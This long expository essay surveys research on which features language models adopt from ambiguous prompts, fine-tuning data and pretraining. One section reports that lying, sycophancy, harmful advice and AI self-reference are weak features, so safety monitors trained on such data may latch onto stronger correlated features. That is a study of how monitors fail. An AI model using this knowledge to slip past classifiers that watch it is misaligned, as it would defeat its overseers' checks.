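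In the second experiment, the instruction never named the relevant feature, but the learner saw up to 20 examples and guessed each label before seeing the answer. Because the two features varied independently, each example after the first had a 50% chance of ruling out one of them. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after *n* examples is therefore (1/2)^(*n*−1), or about 6% after five. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants, though both did much worse than an ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since people doing an online survey get tired or distracted.

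The best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, often couldn't state the rule they were using. When researchers asked them to name the withheld category after the 20 examples, they sometimes identified religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four categories, even though they labelled the sentences well. Asking these models which feature they were following was therefore a poor substitute for testing them on conflict items.

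Some of the instruction-tuned models' skill may have come from training on ambiguous prompts. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two, where it performed as well as text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve davinci's performance.

The researchers also tried a more practical case. They showed text-davinci-002 two commands that created online storage for people with Japanese names, both in Amazon's data centres in Japan, then asked it to do the same for someone with a name like Margaret Richards. The model sometimes changed the location, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily miss the change in a long command. Adding an example that kept the storage in Japan for a name of the same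 national origin as the new one almost eliminated the problem.

### Recognising a familiar task or learning a new rule

One steering result is hard to explain if the model was learning a rule from the examples. When Si and colleagues used deciding examples to steer towards punctuation, the sentiment rule gave the wrong label for eight of the 16 examples. If a learner allows for a 10% chance of error in each label, each of those eight labels is nine times as likely under the punctuation rule as under the sentiment rule, so together they favour punctuation by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. The tuned model still followed sentiment on 98.0% of conflict items.

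If the researchers balanced the changed examples like the others, the prompt also contained as many positive reviews labelled 0 as labelled 1, so it didn't show which digit meant "positive". The model presumably learned that link in training, since datasets of reviews commonly use 1 for positive. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model learned in training. Judging the sentiment of reviews is a much more common exercise than sorting them by their last punctuation mark.

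Researchers often test this idea by flipping the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative" and vice versa. A model that learns from the examples will give the flipped labels, while one that only recognises the task will keep giving the usual ones. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier work found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels but smaller ones could not. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that involved understanding a given text.

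*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) partly explains why small models are near the borderline. It measured how strongly three models with 3 to 4 billion weights favoured one label over the other, in *nats*, the natural logarithm of the odds. With ordinary label words, the examples contributed about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the models' prior knowledge about 2.2 to 2.7. When the two agree, they add up to roughly 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1. With flipped labels they nearly cancel, so a small change in the model or task could change the answer. With invented labels such as "zorp" and "quil", the same parts of the models still carried information from the examples to the answer. The models were therefore learning from the examples, but with flipped labels their prior knowledge of the words opposed what they had learned.

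Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two processes inside Llama, Qwen and Yi models. They took their definitions from a 2023 paper by Jane Pan and colleagues. *Task recognition* means working out from the examples which labels are possible, and *task learning* means working out which inputs go with which label. The researchers scored each of a model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. For a task with two labels, the scores are

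recognition = ‖P**a**‖

learning = **a** · (**w**₁ − **w**₂) ÷ ‖P**a**‖

Here **a** is the list of numbers the head produces, and **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the lists the model uses to calculate the scores of the right and wrong labels. P**a** is the part of **a** that can be built from **w**₁ and **w**₂, and ‖P**a**‖ is its length. A head that raises both labels equally can score highly on recognition but scores zero on learning. The top-scoring heads on the two measures overlapped little, and removing or altering them affected recognition and learning largely separately.

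Recognition in this sense can't explain why a model follows sentiment instead of topic, because both rules use the labels 1 and 0. That choice depends on which link between reviews and labels the model finds, which may be one it knows well or one it has to work out. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found both strategies in models trained on mixtures of artificial tasks. The first matched the prompt to a task from training, while the second worked for new tasks of the same general type. The first behaved like a Bayesian learner with a prior covering only the training tasks, and the second like one with a prior covering the whole type.

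Models can learn some rules from examples alone. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models could only guess at tasks such as working out what made-up words meant until they saw examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model sorted objects by unfamiliar logical rules about as accurately as people did. But models don't always follow a rule they have learned. When some of the examples contradicted the others, the 2026 paper found strong support for both rules in the models' last layers, and the models could still give the wrong answer.

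### Which findings hold for newer models

No one appears to have repeated Si and colleagues' experiments on current models, so the exact percentages describe only GPT-3. The general finding that models have defaults has stronger support. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks whose descriptions left out information, generating ten programs for each. On 50.3% to 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks, all ten programs did the same thing, so rerunning the prompt would not have revealed the ambiguity to a user. The programs varied more on average than those written from full descriptions, so some of the missing details had no firm default.

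Some newer evidence also suggests that instruction tuning changes a model's defaults. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), base models translated some ambiguous sentences in a wider range of ways, while instruction-tuned versions tended to settle on one reading. But the comparison used ambiguous sentences in a clear task, and it rests on a few examples. It does not show what Si and colleagues' results suggested, that tuning moves a model from surface cues to meaning.

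Surface cues still affect some newer models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that they still tend to judge that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave models prompts in which one label went with the longest texts and the other with the shortest. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, generally began to use length to choose the label after about eight examples, and more examples usually strengthened the effect. An average difference of about three words between the two labels' texts could be enough to produce it. Among models from 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, larger ones were not consistently more or less susceptible.

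Schoch and Ji's clearest results came from harder tasks with pairs of sentences, which may explain why they differ from GPT-3's near-total preference for sentiment over length. GPT-3's base model had also followed length about half the time on such a task. Models may follow length more often when the intended feature is hard to detect. After fine-tuning had taught Llama 3 to rely on length, Schoch and Ji also used the effect to counteract that bias, with 16 examples in the prompt that paired length and label the opposite way.

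We don't know whether current models would still ignore an instruction about word overlap. The instruction is simple, and a model that follows instructions well should be able to carry it out, so the old loss of 3.8 points is a poor guide. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but did so inconsistently and were more likely to get worse at it when developers updated them. However, putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the models had difficulty following long, complex instructions.

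The closest thing to a replication is a small test in the 2026 post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which compared 32 pairs of features in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Examples in the prompt ranked the features in roughly the same order as fine-tuning did (a rank correlation of about 0.63), but the winning feature's margin was about one-sixth as large. The model could barely learn to classify from a prompt, so larger models may behave differently. Models can also generalize further from a prompt than from fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models were better at reversing stated relations and drawing simple logical conclusions when the information was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it.

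## Which feature wins when a model is fine-tuned on ambiguous data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model keeps a rule it learns this way, whereas a prompt affects only the answers that follow it. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose. By accident, every training passage that contains code is in Spanish, and every passage of plain prose is in English.

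| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | X | ? |
| **English** | ? | Y |

In a study published in August 2026, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on passages whose labels fit a rule about code and a rule about language equally well. The model learned the rule about language, labelling Spanish prose X and English code Y.

The same study, which also tried 32 pairs of features in prompts, ran this kind of contest between 37 features of text. Some concern form, such as whether a passage is in capitals or in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits ("notes" becomes "n0t35"). Others concern style, structure or content, such as whether the passage is formal, tells a story or makes a false claim. The researchers could fill all four cells of the grid for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each of these pairs twice, the second time using the other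 two cells (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the right two features. Both labels covered the same topics, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. The researchers trained some classifiers by fine-tuning the whole model to answer X or Y after reading a passage, and others by fitting linear probes to the unmodified model's activations. One probe used the activations averaged over the whole passage, and another used only those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

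### One number for each feature

The researchers measured, in nats, how firmly a classifier followed a feature. Zero nats means even odds, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

For two features A and B, the *feature difference* is the average number of nats by which the classifier favours A's answer over B's in the two cells left out of training. Suppose it favours X for Spanish prose by 6 nats and Y for English code by 4. Both answers follow language, so the feature difference is 5 nats in favour of language. Averaging over the two cells cancels any constant bias towards one label. A classifier that always favours X by 6 nats scores +6 for language on Spanish prose and −6 on English code, so its feature difference is zero.

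The researchers then looked for a number *s* for each feature, its *feature strength*, such that

feature difference between A and B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

held as closely as possible across all the pairs. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them, even if they have never met. The standard Elo system also converts differences into odds, and one nat corresponds to about 174 rating points. However, a gap in feature strength predicts how confident a classifier will be about a passage, not how often a feature would win if someone repeated the training.

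One number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most winners. This would not have worked if the features had behaved like rock, paper and scissors, where each beats one of the others and loses to the other. But when feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and in 99.7% with probes. The researchers also left out each pair in turn, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

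These figures are high, but the researchers had already tested each feature against about 35 others when they made the prediction. The test shows that the contests are consistent with each other, not that anyone could predict the strength of a 38th feature before trying it against some of the others.

### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and the language a passage is written in were among the strongest features, and both show in almost every word. Among the weakest were lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it) and the writer's references to being an AI. This is a problem for anyone training a monitor to catch such behaviour, because the monitor may instead learn a stronger feature that appears in the same examples.

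A feature may be weak because a model with only 1.7 billion weights can hardly detect it. To notice a lie, for example, a model has to know the truth, and a small model knows much less than a large one. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a model with 27 billion weights, all the safety-related features became stronger. Harmfulness gained the most and could compete with more of the other features, but the remaining safety-related features mostly stayed near the bottom. So size explains some of the weakness, but apparently not all of it.

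A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the ranking also depends on which layer is probed. The language of the text was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but much weaker in the middle. The feature for whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent more abstract properties of a text. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were weak at every depth.

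### Why a probe follows the larger signal

For probes, simple algebra explains most of the ranking. Let **m** be the average activation over all four kinds of passage. Suppose Spanish adds a fixed list of numbers **u** to **m** and English subtracts it, while code adds another list **v** and prose subtracts it.

| Passage | Average activations | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | **m** + **u** + **v** | X |
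| English prose | **m** − **u** − **v** | Y |
| Spanish prose | **m** + **u** − **v** | none |
| English code | **m** − **u** + **v** | none |

A simple probe finds the direction from the average Y passage to the average X passage, which is the direction of **u** + **v**. It then labels a new passage according to which side of the midpoint, **m**, the passage falls on. To score Spanish prose, subtract **m** and multiply by that direction:

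(**u** − **v**) · (**u** + **v**) = **u**·**u** + **u**·**v** − **v**·**u** − **v**·**v** = ‖**u**‖² − ‖**v**‖²

The cross terms **u**·**v** and **v**·**u** are equal and cancel, so the score is the squared length of **u** minus the squared length of **v**. If **u** has length 3 and **v** has length 2, Spanish prose scores 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe labels it X. English code scores −5 and is labeled Y. The probe sorts both texts by language because language changes the activations more than code does.

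The result has the same form as the definition of feature strength, with ‖**u**‖² as the strength of language. This explains why one number per feature is enough and why the winners form an almost perfect ranking. The cross terms cancel even if the model represents the two features in similar directions. They also cancel if the probe trains on Spanish prose and English code instead, so reversing the pairing should not change the winner, and in the experiments with probes it almost never did.

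Real activations don't add up exactly as the derivation assumes, and the probes only roughly followed the direction it gives. But the size of the change in the activations still fit the probes' ranking well, even for odd features such as a random string of characters.

The explanation works less well for fine-tuning, which changes how the model computes its activations. Fixed marks, such as a planted word or a set opening sentence, were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations would suggest. One planted word may hardly alter an average over a whole passage, but attention heads can learn to find it and carry the information to the point where the model answers. The researchers suspect this is the reason but could not establish it. Their supporting evidence is that the change in activations at that point had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength,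 compared with 0.63 for the change averaged over the passage.

### Features that are easy to extract

Earlier research found that neural networks rely more on features that are easy to decode. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a network trained on several features that predict the label may mainly strengthen one of them, usually the one that was easiest to decode before training. Sometimes the network relied more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicted the label better. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a similar bias in classifiers built on a network's learned representations. They relied equally on an easy and a hard feature when both were poor predictors of the label, but much more on the easy one when both were good.

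In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to fine-tuned language models to explain a failure of BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another by their word overlap, as GPT-3's base model often did, even when word order changed the meaning. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with complete word overlap were labelled "follows", so the shortcut usually gave the right answer.

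Lovering and colleagues proposed that two things determine which feature a model uses. One is the *evidence* against the spurious feature, which they measured as the proportion of training examples that have the spurious feature without the intended one. The other is how *extractable* each feature is, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to detect it from the model's representations.

They measured extractability by *minimum description length*. In this measure, a sender and a receiver both have the sentences, and the sender has to transmit a label for each one that marks whether it has a certain feature. Both train the same classifier on the labels as they arrive, and the better it predicts the next labels, the fewer bits the sender has to transmit. A label takes one bit if the classifier gives it a probability of 50%, but only 0.15 bits if the probability is 90%, so the total is small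 for a feature that the classifier learns quickly. The *relative extractability* of the intended feature is the spurious feature's total divided by the intended feature's total, so a high value means that the intended feature is comparatively easy to extract.

In a first test, small networks with no pretraining classified lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, the two features were about equally easy to learn, and the networks learned the right rule from 200 deciding examples among 200,000. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 1,000 times that of the spurious feature, and the networks failed to learn the right rule even with a large share of deciding examples.

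Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious one was whether the sentence began with certain words, such as "often". For each pair, they found the least evidence a model needed to perform nearly perfectly. The more extractable the intended feature was, the less evidence the models needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. With 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2, so the relationship could be very weak there. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models usually learned it even if the two always appeared together in training.

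Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature. Their measure of extractability lets the classifier adjust all of the model's weights, so it is close to a measure of how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature by itself. This makes it less surprising that the measure predicts which feature fine-tuning learns when two compete. It may also explain why the measure works for fine-tuned models, while the size of a feature's effect on the original activations works best for probes.

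In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on the text it produces instead of being shown the right answer. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing positively if the intended feature was present and negatively if it was absent. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

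When the training prompts gave no reason to prefer either feature, GPT-2 earned more reward on conflict items if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. With the easiest intended features, it needed no deciding examples in training to earn a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature. It needed 5% of the training prompts to be deciding examples when the intended feature was the rating, and 50% when the intended feature depended on counting spaces. At 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts called for a positive tone, and GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text every time.

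Cruz and colleagues warn that the picture may be more complicated for larger models and for real tasks with many features. They also excluded runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs where training had worked to some extent.

### Changing the winner

In the 2026 study, naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually moved the model towards that feature, even when it had been losing. The study tested this across 1,326 combinations of a feature pair and a named feature. One prompt, for example, told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. A related method, inoculation prompting, names an unwanted behaviour during training to suppress it later. The model relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because there was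 little room for its reliance on them to increase. With 27 billion weights, naming worked even for lying. Putting the same instruction in front of the passages barely changed the probe results, so the instruction seems to affect the model's answer more than its representation of the text.

Making a feature more obvious had a smaller effect. The researchers could do this for 33 of the features, for example by making every sentence of a passage a blatant lie. On average, this moved fine-tuned models 3.7 nats towards the feature that had been losing, which multiplies its odds by about 40. That was enough to reverse 58% of near-ties, but larger gaps were often 10 to 30 nats. For probes, the average shift was 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of 663 pairs.

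One classifier was trained on passages in which emotional language and lying went together. It was then tested on an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It still classified the passage as flat and truthful, with odds of about 270 to 1.

The researchers also added counterexamples, passages from the two missing cells with labels that followed the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues reported evidence as a share, but this may not conflict with the later finding. In the grammar experiments, for instance, the training set started from 2,000 examples each time, so a larger share also meant a larger number. If the number matters rather than the share, a developer with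 a few dozen counterexamples needn't discard ambiguous data to raise their share.

### A third labelled cell

The researchers also filled in one of the two missing cells with examples labelled according to the weaker feature, then tested the model on the last cell. This moved nearly every pair towards that feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the model labelled the fourth cell correctly for 69% of the pairs. This method consistently failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviour. When the stronger feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, adding the third cell had almost no effect.

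A third cell does not fully settle the task, as with the daxes and feps. If the developer labels Spanish prose Y, the examples fit both a rule that gives X to all code and a combined rule that gives X only to code in Spanish. A model that gets English code wrong may therefore have learned the combined rule rather than the language rule.

Something similar may have happened in the experiments with lists of numbers. Their training data included lists with both features, lists with neither, and lists with only the spurious one. The networks learned to label lists with both features correctly, but for the harder features they failed on lists that had only the intended feature. A rule that requires both features would produce this pattern. Cruz and colleagues also had mixed results on prompts with only the intended feature, and they suggest that GPT-2 may have learned a separate response for each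 kind of prompt in its training data. Counterexamples with only the spurious feature can teach a model that this feature is not enough by itself, without teaching it that the intended feature is enough.

### Ties and reversed pairings

When two features were about equally strong, the model often learned neither. In about 40% of the training runs on such pairs, the trained model confidently gave the same label to almost every passage. Repeating the training on the same data could also change which feature the model learned. If a developer trains a model once and it follows the intended feature, that result may therefore be due to chance.

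For some pairs of features, the result of fine-tuning depended on which two combinations of values the researchers used. The model learned mood when they paired confident writing with a happy mood and hedged writing with a sad one, but it learned confidence when they swapped the moods. Results also reversed in this way for sycophancy against hedging and sycophancy against remarks in parentheses. Giving each feature a single strength can't explain these reversals, because the strengths would be the same in both pairings. Reversals tended to happen when the model represented the two features in similar ways, but not always, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation.

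### How far the ranking holds

The ranking was similar in other models. On 100 pairs, the probes' ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings in four models of 7 to 32 billion weights, including Llama and OLMo models. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92. The researchers also taught the model to behave differently with the two kinds of passage, for example cheerfully with one and gloomily with the other. For pairs with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the classifier.

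Changing the training method made little difference either. For clear-cut pairs of features, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced the same winners as ordinary fine-tuning. By contrast, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found that the best method depended on the task. DPO and a related method could be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that relied heavily on context. The spurious features in that study had a correlation strength of 10% or 90%, so the training data contained exceptions. The methods could differ in how well they learn from exceptions and still favor the same feature when there are none.

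The ranking only partly held when the researchers increased the number of competing features from two to six. This is a serious limitation because real training data usually contains many features that occur together.

AI agents carried out most of the study's experiments, and its author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong. The author still puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The main worry is the generated passages, which the author checked only in part. If passages with lies also differed from truthful ones in some unintended way, a classifier could have learned that difference instead. Several obvious differences seem not to matter much. Length predicted the winning feature 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout 50%, no better than guessing. The words in the passages predicted it about 67% of the time, but some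 features, such as language, necessarily change the words.

### Learning from weights and learning from a prompt

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly by giving 18 models the same examples in both ways. The examples came from artificial languages, whose sentences were strings of symbols generated by a grammar. The researchers tested whether the models gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. Fine-tuning usually worked better for the language in the examples, and the two methods worked about equally well for related languages.

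Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether both methods made the same strings easy or hard for a model to predict. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew, so the two methods seem to start with similar predictions and then diverge. The correlation is weak evidence about defaults, because two learners can have difficulty with the same strings and still follow different features on conflict items.

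*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the choice between features. A straight line divided all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", and the model had to learn the line from labelled pairs. Many lines fit a small set of examples. When Llama 3 learned from a prompt, it favoured the line that separates pairs by which number is larger. It also tended to repeat a label when a number from an earlier example came up again. Fine-tuning also worked better for some lines than others, but the bias towards comparing the two numbers was weaker.

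The order of the examples could override the numbers. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the next label in the pattern, even pairs the prompt had already labelled the other way.

After fine-tuning, the model's activations formed two clusters, one for each label, while in-context learning preserved more of the differences between individual inputs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning suppresses features the task does not need, which could explain why it sometimes generalizes less well. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether preventing the clustering would improve generalization.

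*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* shows how narrow a rule learned from fine-tuning can be. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, while for others the training data included both orders. The model then had to choose the right name for a description from the first group. Its accuracy was close to zero because, for every description, it preferred names that had come after a description in training. When the training sentences were given in the prompt instead, it was nearly always right. The gap largely closed when the researchers gave a model the training data in a prompt, had it draw inferences, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning examples.

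Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, labelled three cells of a two-by-two grid and tested the fourth. In terms of the cubes and spheres, red cubes and red spheres are daxes, blue spheres are feps, and the learner has to label a blue cube. The simplest rule uses only colour, which makes the blue cube a fep. But a learner that compares the blue cube with each example has no reason to prefer either label, because the cube shares its shape with a dax and its colour with a fep.

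In experiments by Chan and colleagues, small transformers trained on artificial data always followed the simple rule when they learned the examples through weight updates. When the examples were in the prompt, the models chose the two labels equally often, as a learner that compares examples would. Fine-tuning with three labelled cells had a lower success rate, 69%, but Chan and colleagues had designed their two features to be equally easy. A preference for simple rules may not be enough when the feature in the simple rule is much weaker than the other feature.

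Unlike the small transformers, a pretrained language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the simple rule when the prompt contained words for colours and shapes, while a model with one billion weights only compared examples. The larger model also preferred colour to shape when the examples favoured neither, unlike most children and the more recent vision-language models. After Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that could be solved only by finding a simple rule, it also followed simple rules when it learned from a prompt. They suggest that ordinary text gives language models similar practice, but that only larger models make use of it.

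## How a model's early training sets its defaults

The language models in the prompting and fine-tuning experiments already had their defaults when researchers tested them. To find out where a default comes from, researchers have to train models from scratch and change one part of the training at a time. Nobody can do this fully with children. The psychologists who taught toddlers "wif" and "zup" could add only about two hours of play to the children's other experiences.

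### Grammar against surface cues

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa-style models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They trained three models each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also used RoBERTa-base, a public model pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned all 13 models on 20 underdetermined tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features.

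In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". Finding the main verb takes some knowledge of sentence structure. "Cats who are eating mice purr" contains an "-ing" verb, but its main verb is "purr". The order of "the" and "a" is a surface feature, which can be checked without that knowledge. Other surface features were sentence length, whether the sentence contained "the", and whether it was in title case (With Capitals Like This).

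The researchers scored each model on conflict items by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical rule's answers. A score of 1 means that the model always followed grammar, and −1 means that it always followed the surface feature. If a model uses both labels equally often, the score is

2 × (share of conflict items on which it follows grammar) − 1,

so a model that follows grammar on 75% of them scores 0.5.

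When taught each feature on its own, most models learned it almost perfectly, even with little pretraining. But models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words often failed to learn two grammatical features, and the researchers left these failed cases out of the overall results.

All 12 of the models trained on less data clearly preferred surface features. Only RoBERTa-base used grammatical features with any consistency, and it still chose the surface feature much of the time. The models therefore learned to detect grammatical features long before they preferred them.

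The researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples that fit only the grammatical rule. This showed differences between models that all had the same default.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully achieved with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
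| About 30 billion | Already changing over with none |

The trend is clear, but the last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, does not isolate the effect of quantity. RoBERTa-base, the only model at 30 billion words, was also trained on news and other web text, and there were no models between the two amounts for comparison. The researchers also allowed smaller models for the smaller datasets, so model size may account for part of the trend.

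### Training on as many words as a child hears

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child would need at least 4,000 years to hear 30 billion. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition first held in 2023, researchers train the best model they can with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, tested the first entries on six of the 20 tasks, along with two models trained on far more text. The table gives each model's average score and its scores on two of the tasks. The "control construction" is the grammar of "Sue is eager to sleep", which says that Sue is eager, whereas "Sue is likely to sleep" doesn't say that Sue herself is likely.

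| Model | Training text | Average of six tasks | Main verb against order of "the" and "a" | Control construction against presence of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | −0.96 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | −0.37 | −0.94 | 0.46 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
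| OPT-125M (a baseline) | 100 million words | −0.39 | −0.99 | 0.35 |

Most entries favoured surface features, consistent with the 2020 results. But two models trained on 100 million words leaned towards grammar, while Llama 2 did not, so a grammatical preference doesn't require billions of different words. It may still require a lot of training. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total. Contextualizer's developers recombined passages from the same corpus in 40 ways, which gave it as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words.

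The averages also hide differences between tasks. ELC-BERT almost always followed grammar on one task and mostly ignored it on another, so its average score of 0.10 doesn't mean it had no preference.

RoBERTa-base had the strongest grammatical preference in 2020 but scored −0.37 here. The six tasks leave out sentence length, which competes only weakly with grammar, and that would lower the average. This can't fully explain the difference, because in 2020 the model usually preferred grammar to the presence of "the", but here it scored −0.95 when the grammatical feature was the main verb. The two studies fine-tuned their models differently, so I would give more weight to the trend across models than to any one model's score.

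The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, fine-tuned models to turn statements into questions, such as "The newts do see the yak" into "Do the newts see the yak?" Two rules fit the training examples: move the first helping verb to the front, or move the main clause's helping verb. The rules give different results for "The newts that have slept do see the yak", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Have the newts that slept do see the yak?" The table shows how often models with the same architecture began the question with the right verb.

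| Pretraining text | Words | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

A model trained first on 5 million words of speech to children was right more often than one trained first on 100 million words of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, the model needed 1 billion words to be right more than half the time. Mueller and Linzen suggest that speech to children helps because it uses fewer different words, so each one recurs in more contexts, and because its short sentences have a clearer structure. Their experiments didn't test these two reasons separately. Mixing speech to children into the other text didn't help, perhaps because the styles were too different.

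In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, however, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) conclude from other studies that models trained on 100 million words or fewer mostly follow surface rules, and that speech to children has no consistent benefit. For example, GPT-2 models scored the same on a general test of grammar whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations or of Wikipedia. That test measures whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, not which rule it would pick if two fitted, so the result doesn't contradict Mueller and Linzen's.

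Another finding by Yedetore and colleagues conflicts more directly with the claim that speech to children teaches a grammatical default. Models they trained only on children's conversations failed to learn the right rule for questions. These models differed in architecture and training objective from Mueller and Linzen's, which the review leaves out of its comparison. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from one type of model and, for the most part, one grammatical rule.

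### Looking for an overhypothesis in a language model

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a model trained only to predict the next word can learn that things with the same name share a shape, a belief that Kemp and colleagues attributed to children.

The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" stands for a shape, "zeppo" for a colour and "frell" for a texture. Every blicket was mundi, but blickets varied in colour and texture. The text had 32 nouns, each with 12 to 16 examples, and ten words for each feature. Cacioli trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights on this text and on seven altered versions. One version made a randomly chosen feature the consistent one for each noun, one left out the nouns, and another made all the feature words equally common. Cacioli trained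 three model sizes from five random starts on each of the eight texts, for a total of 120 training runs.

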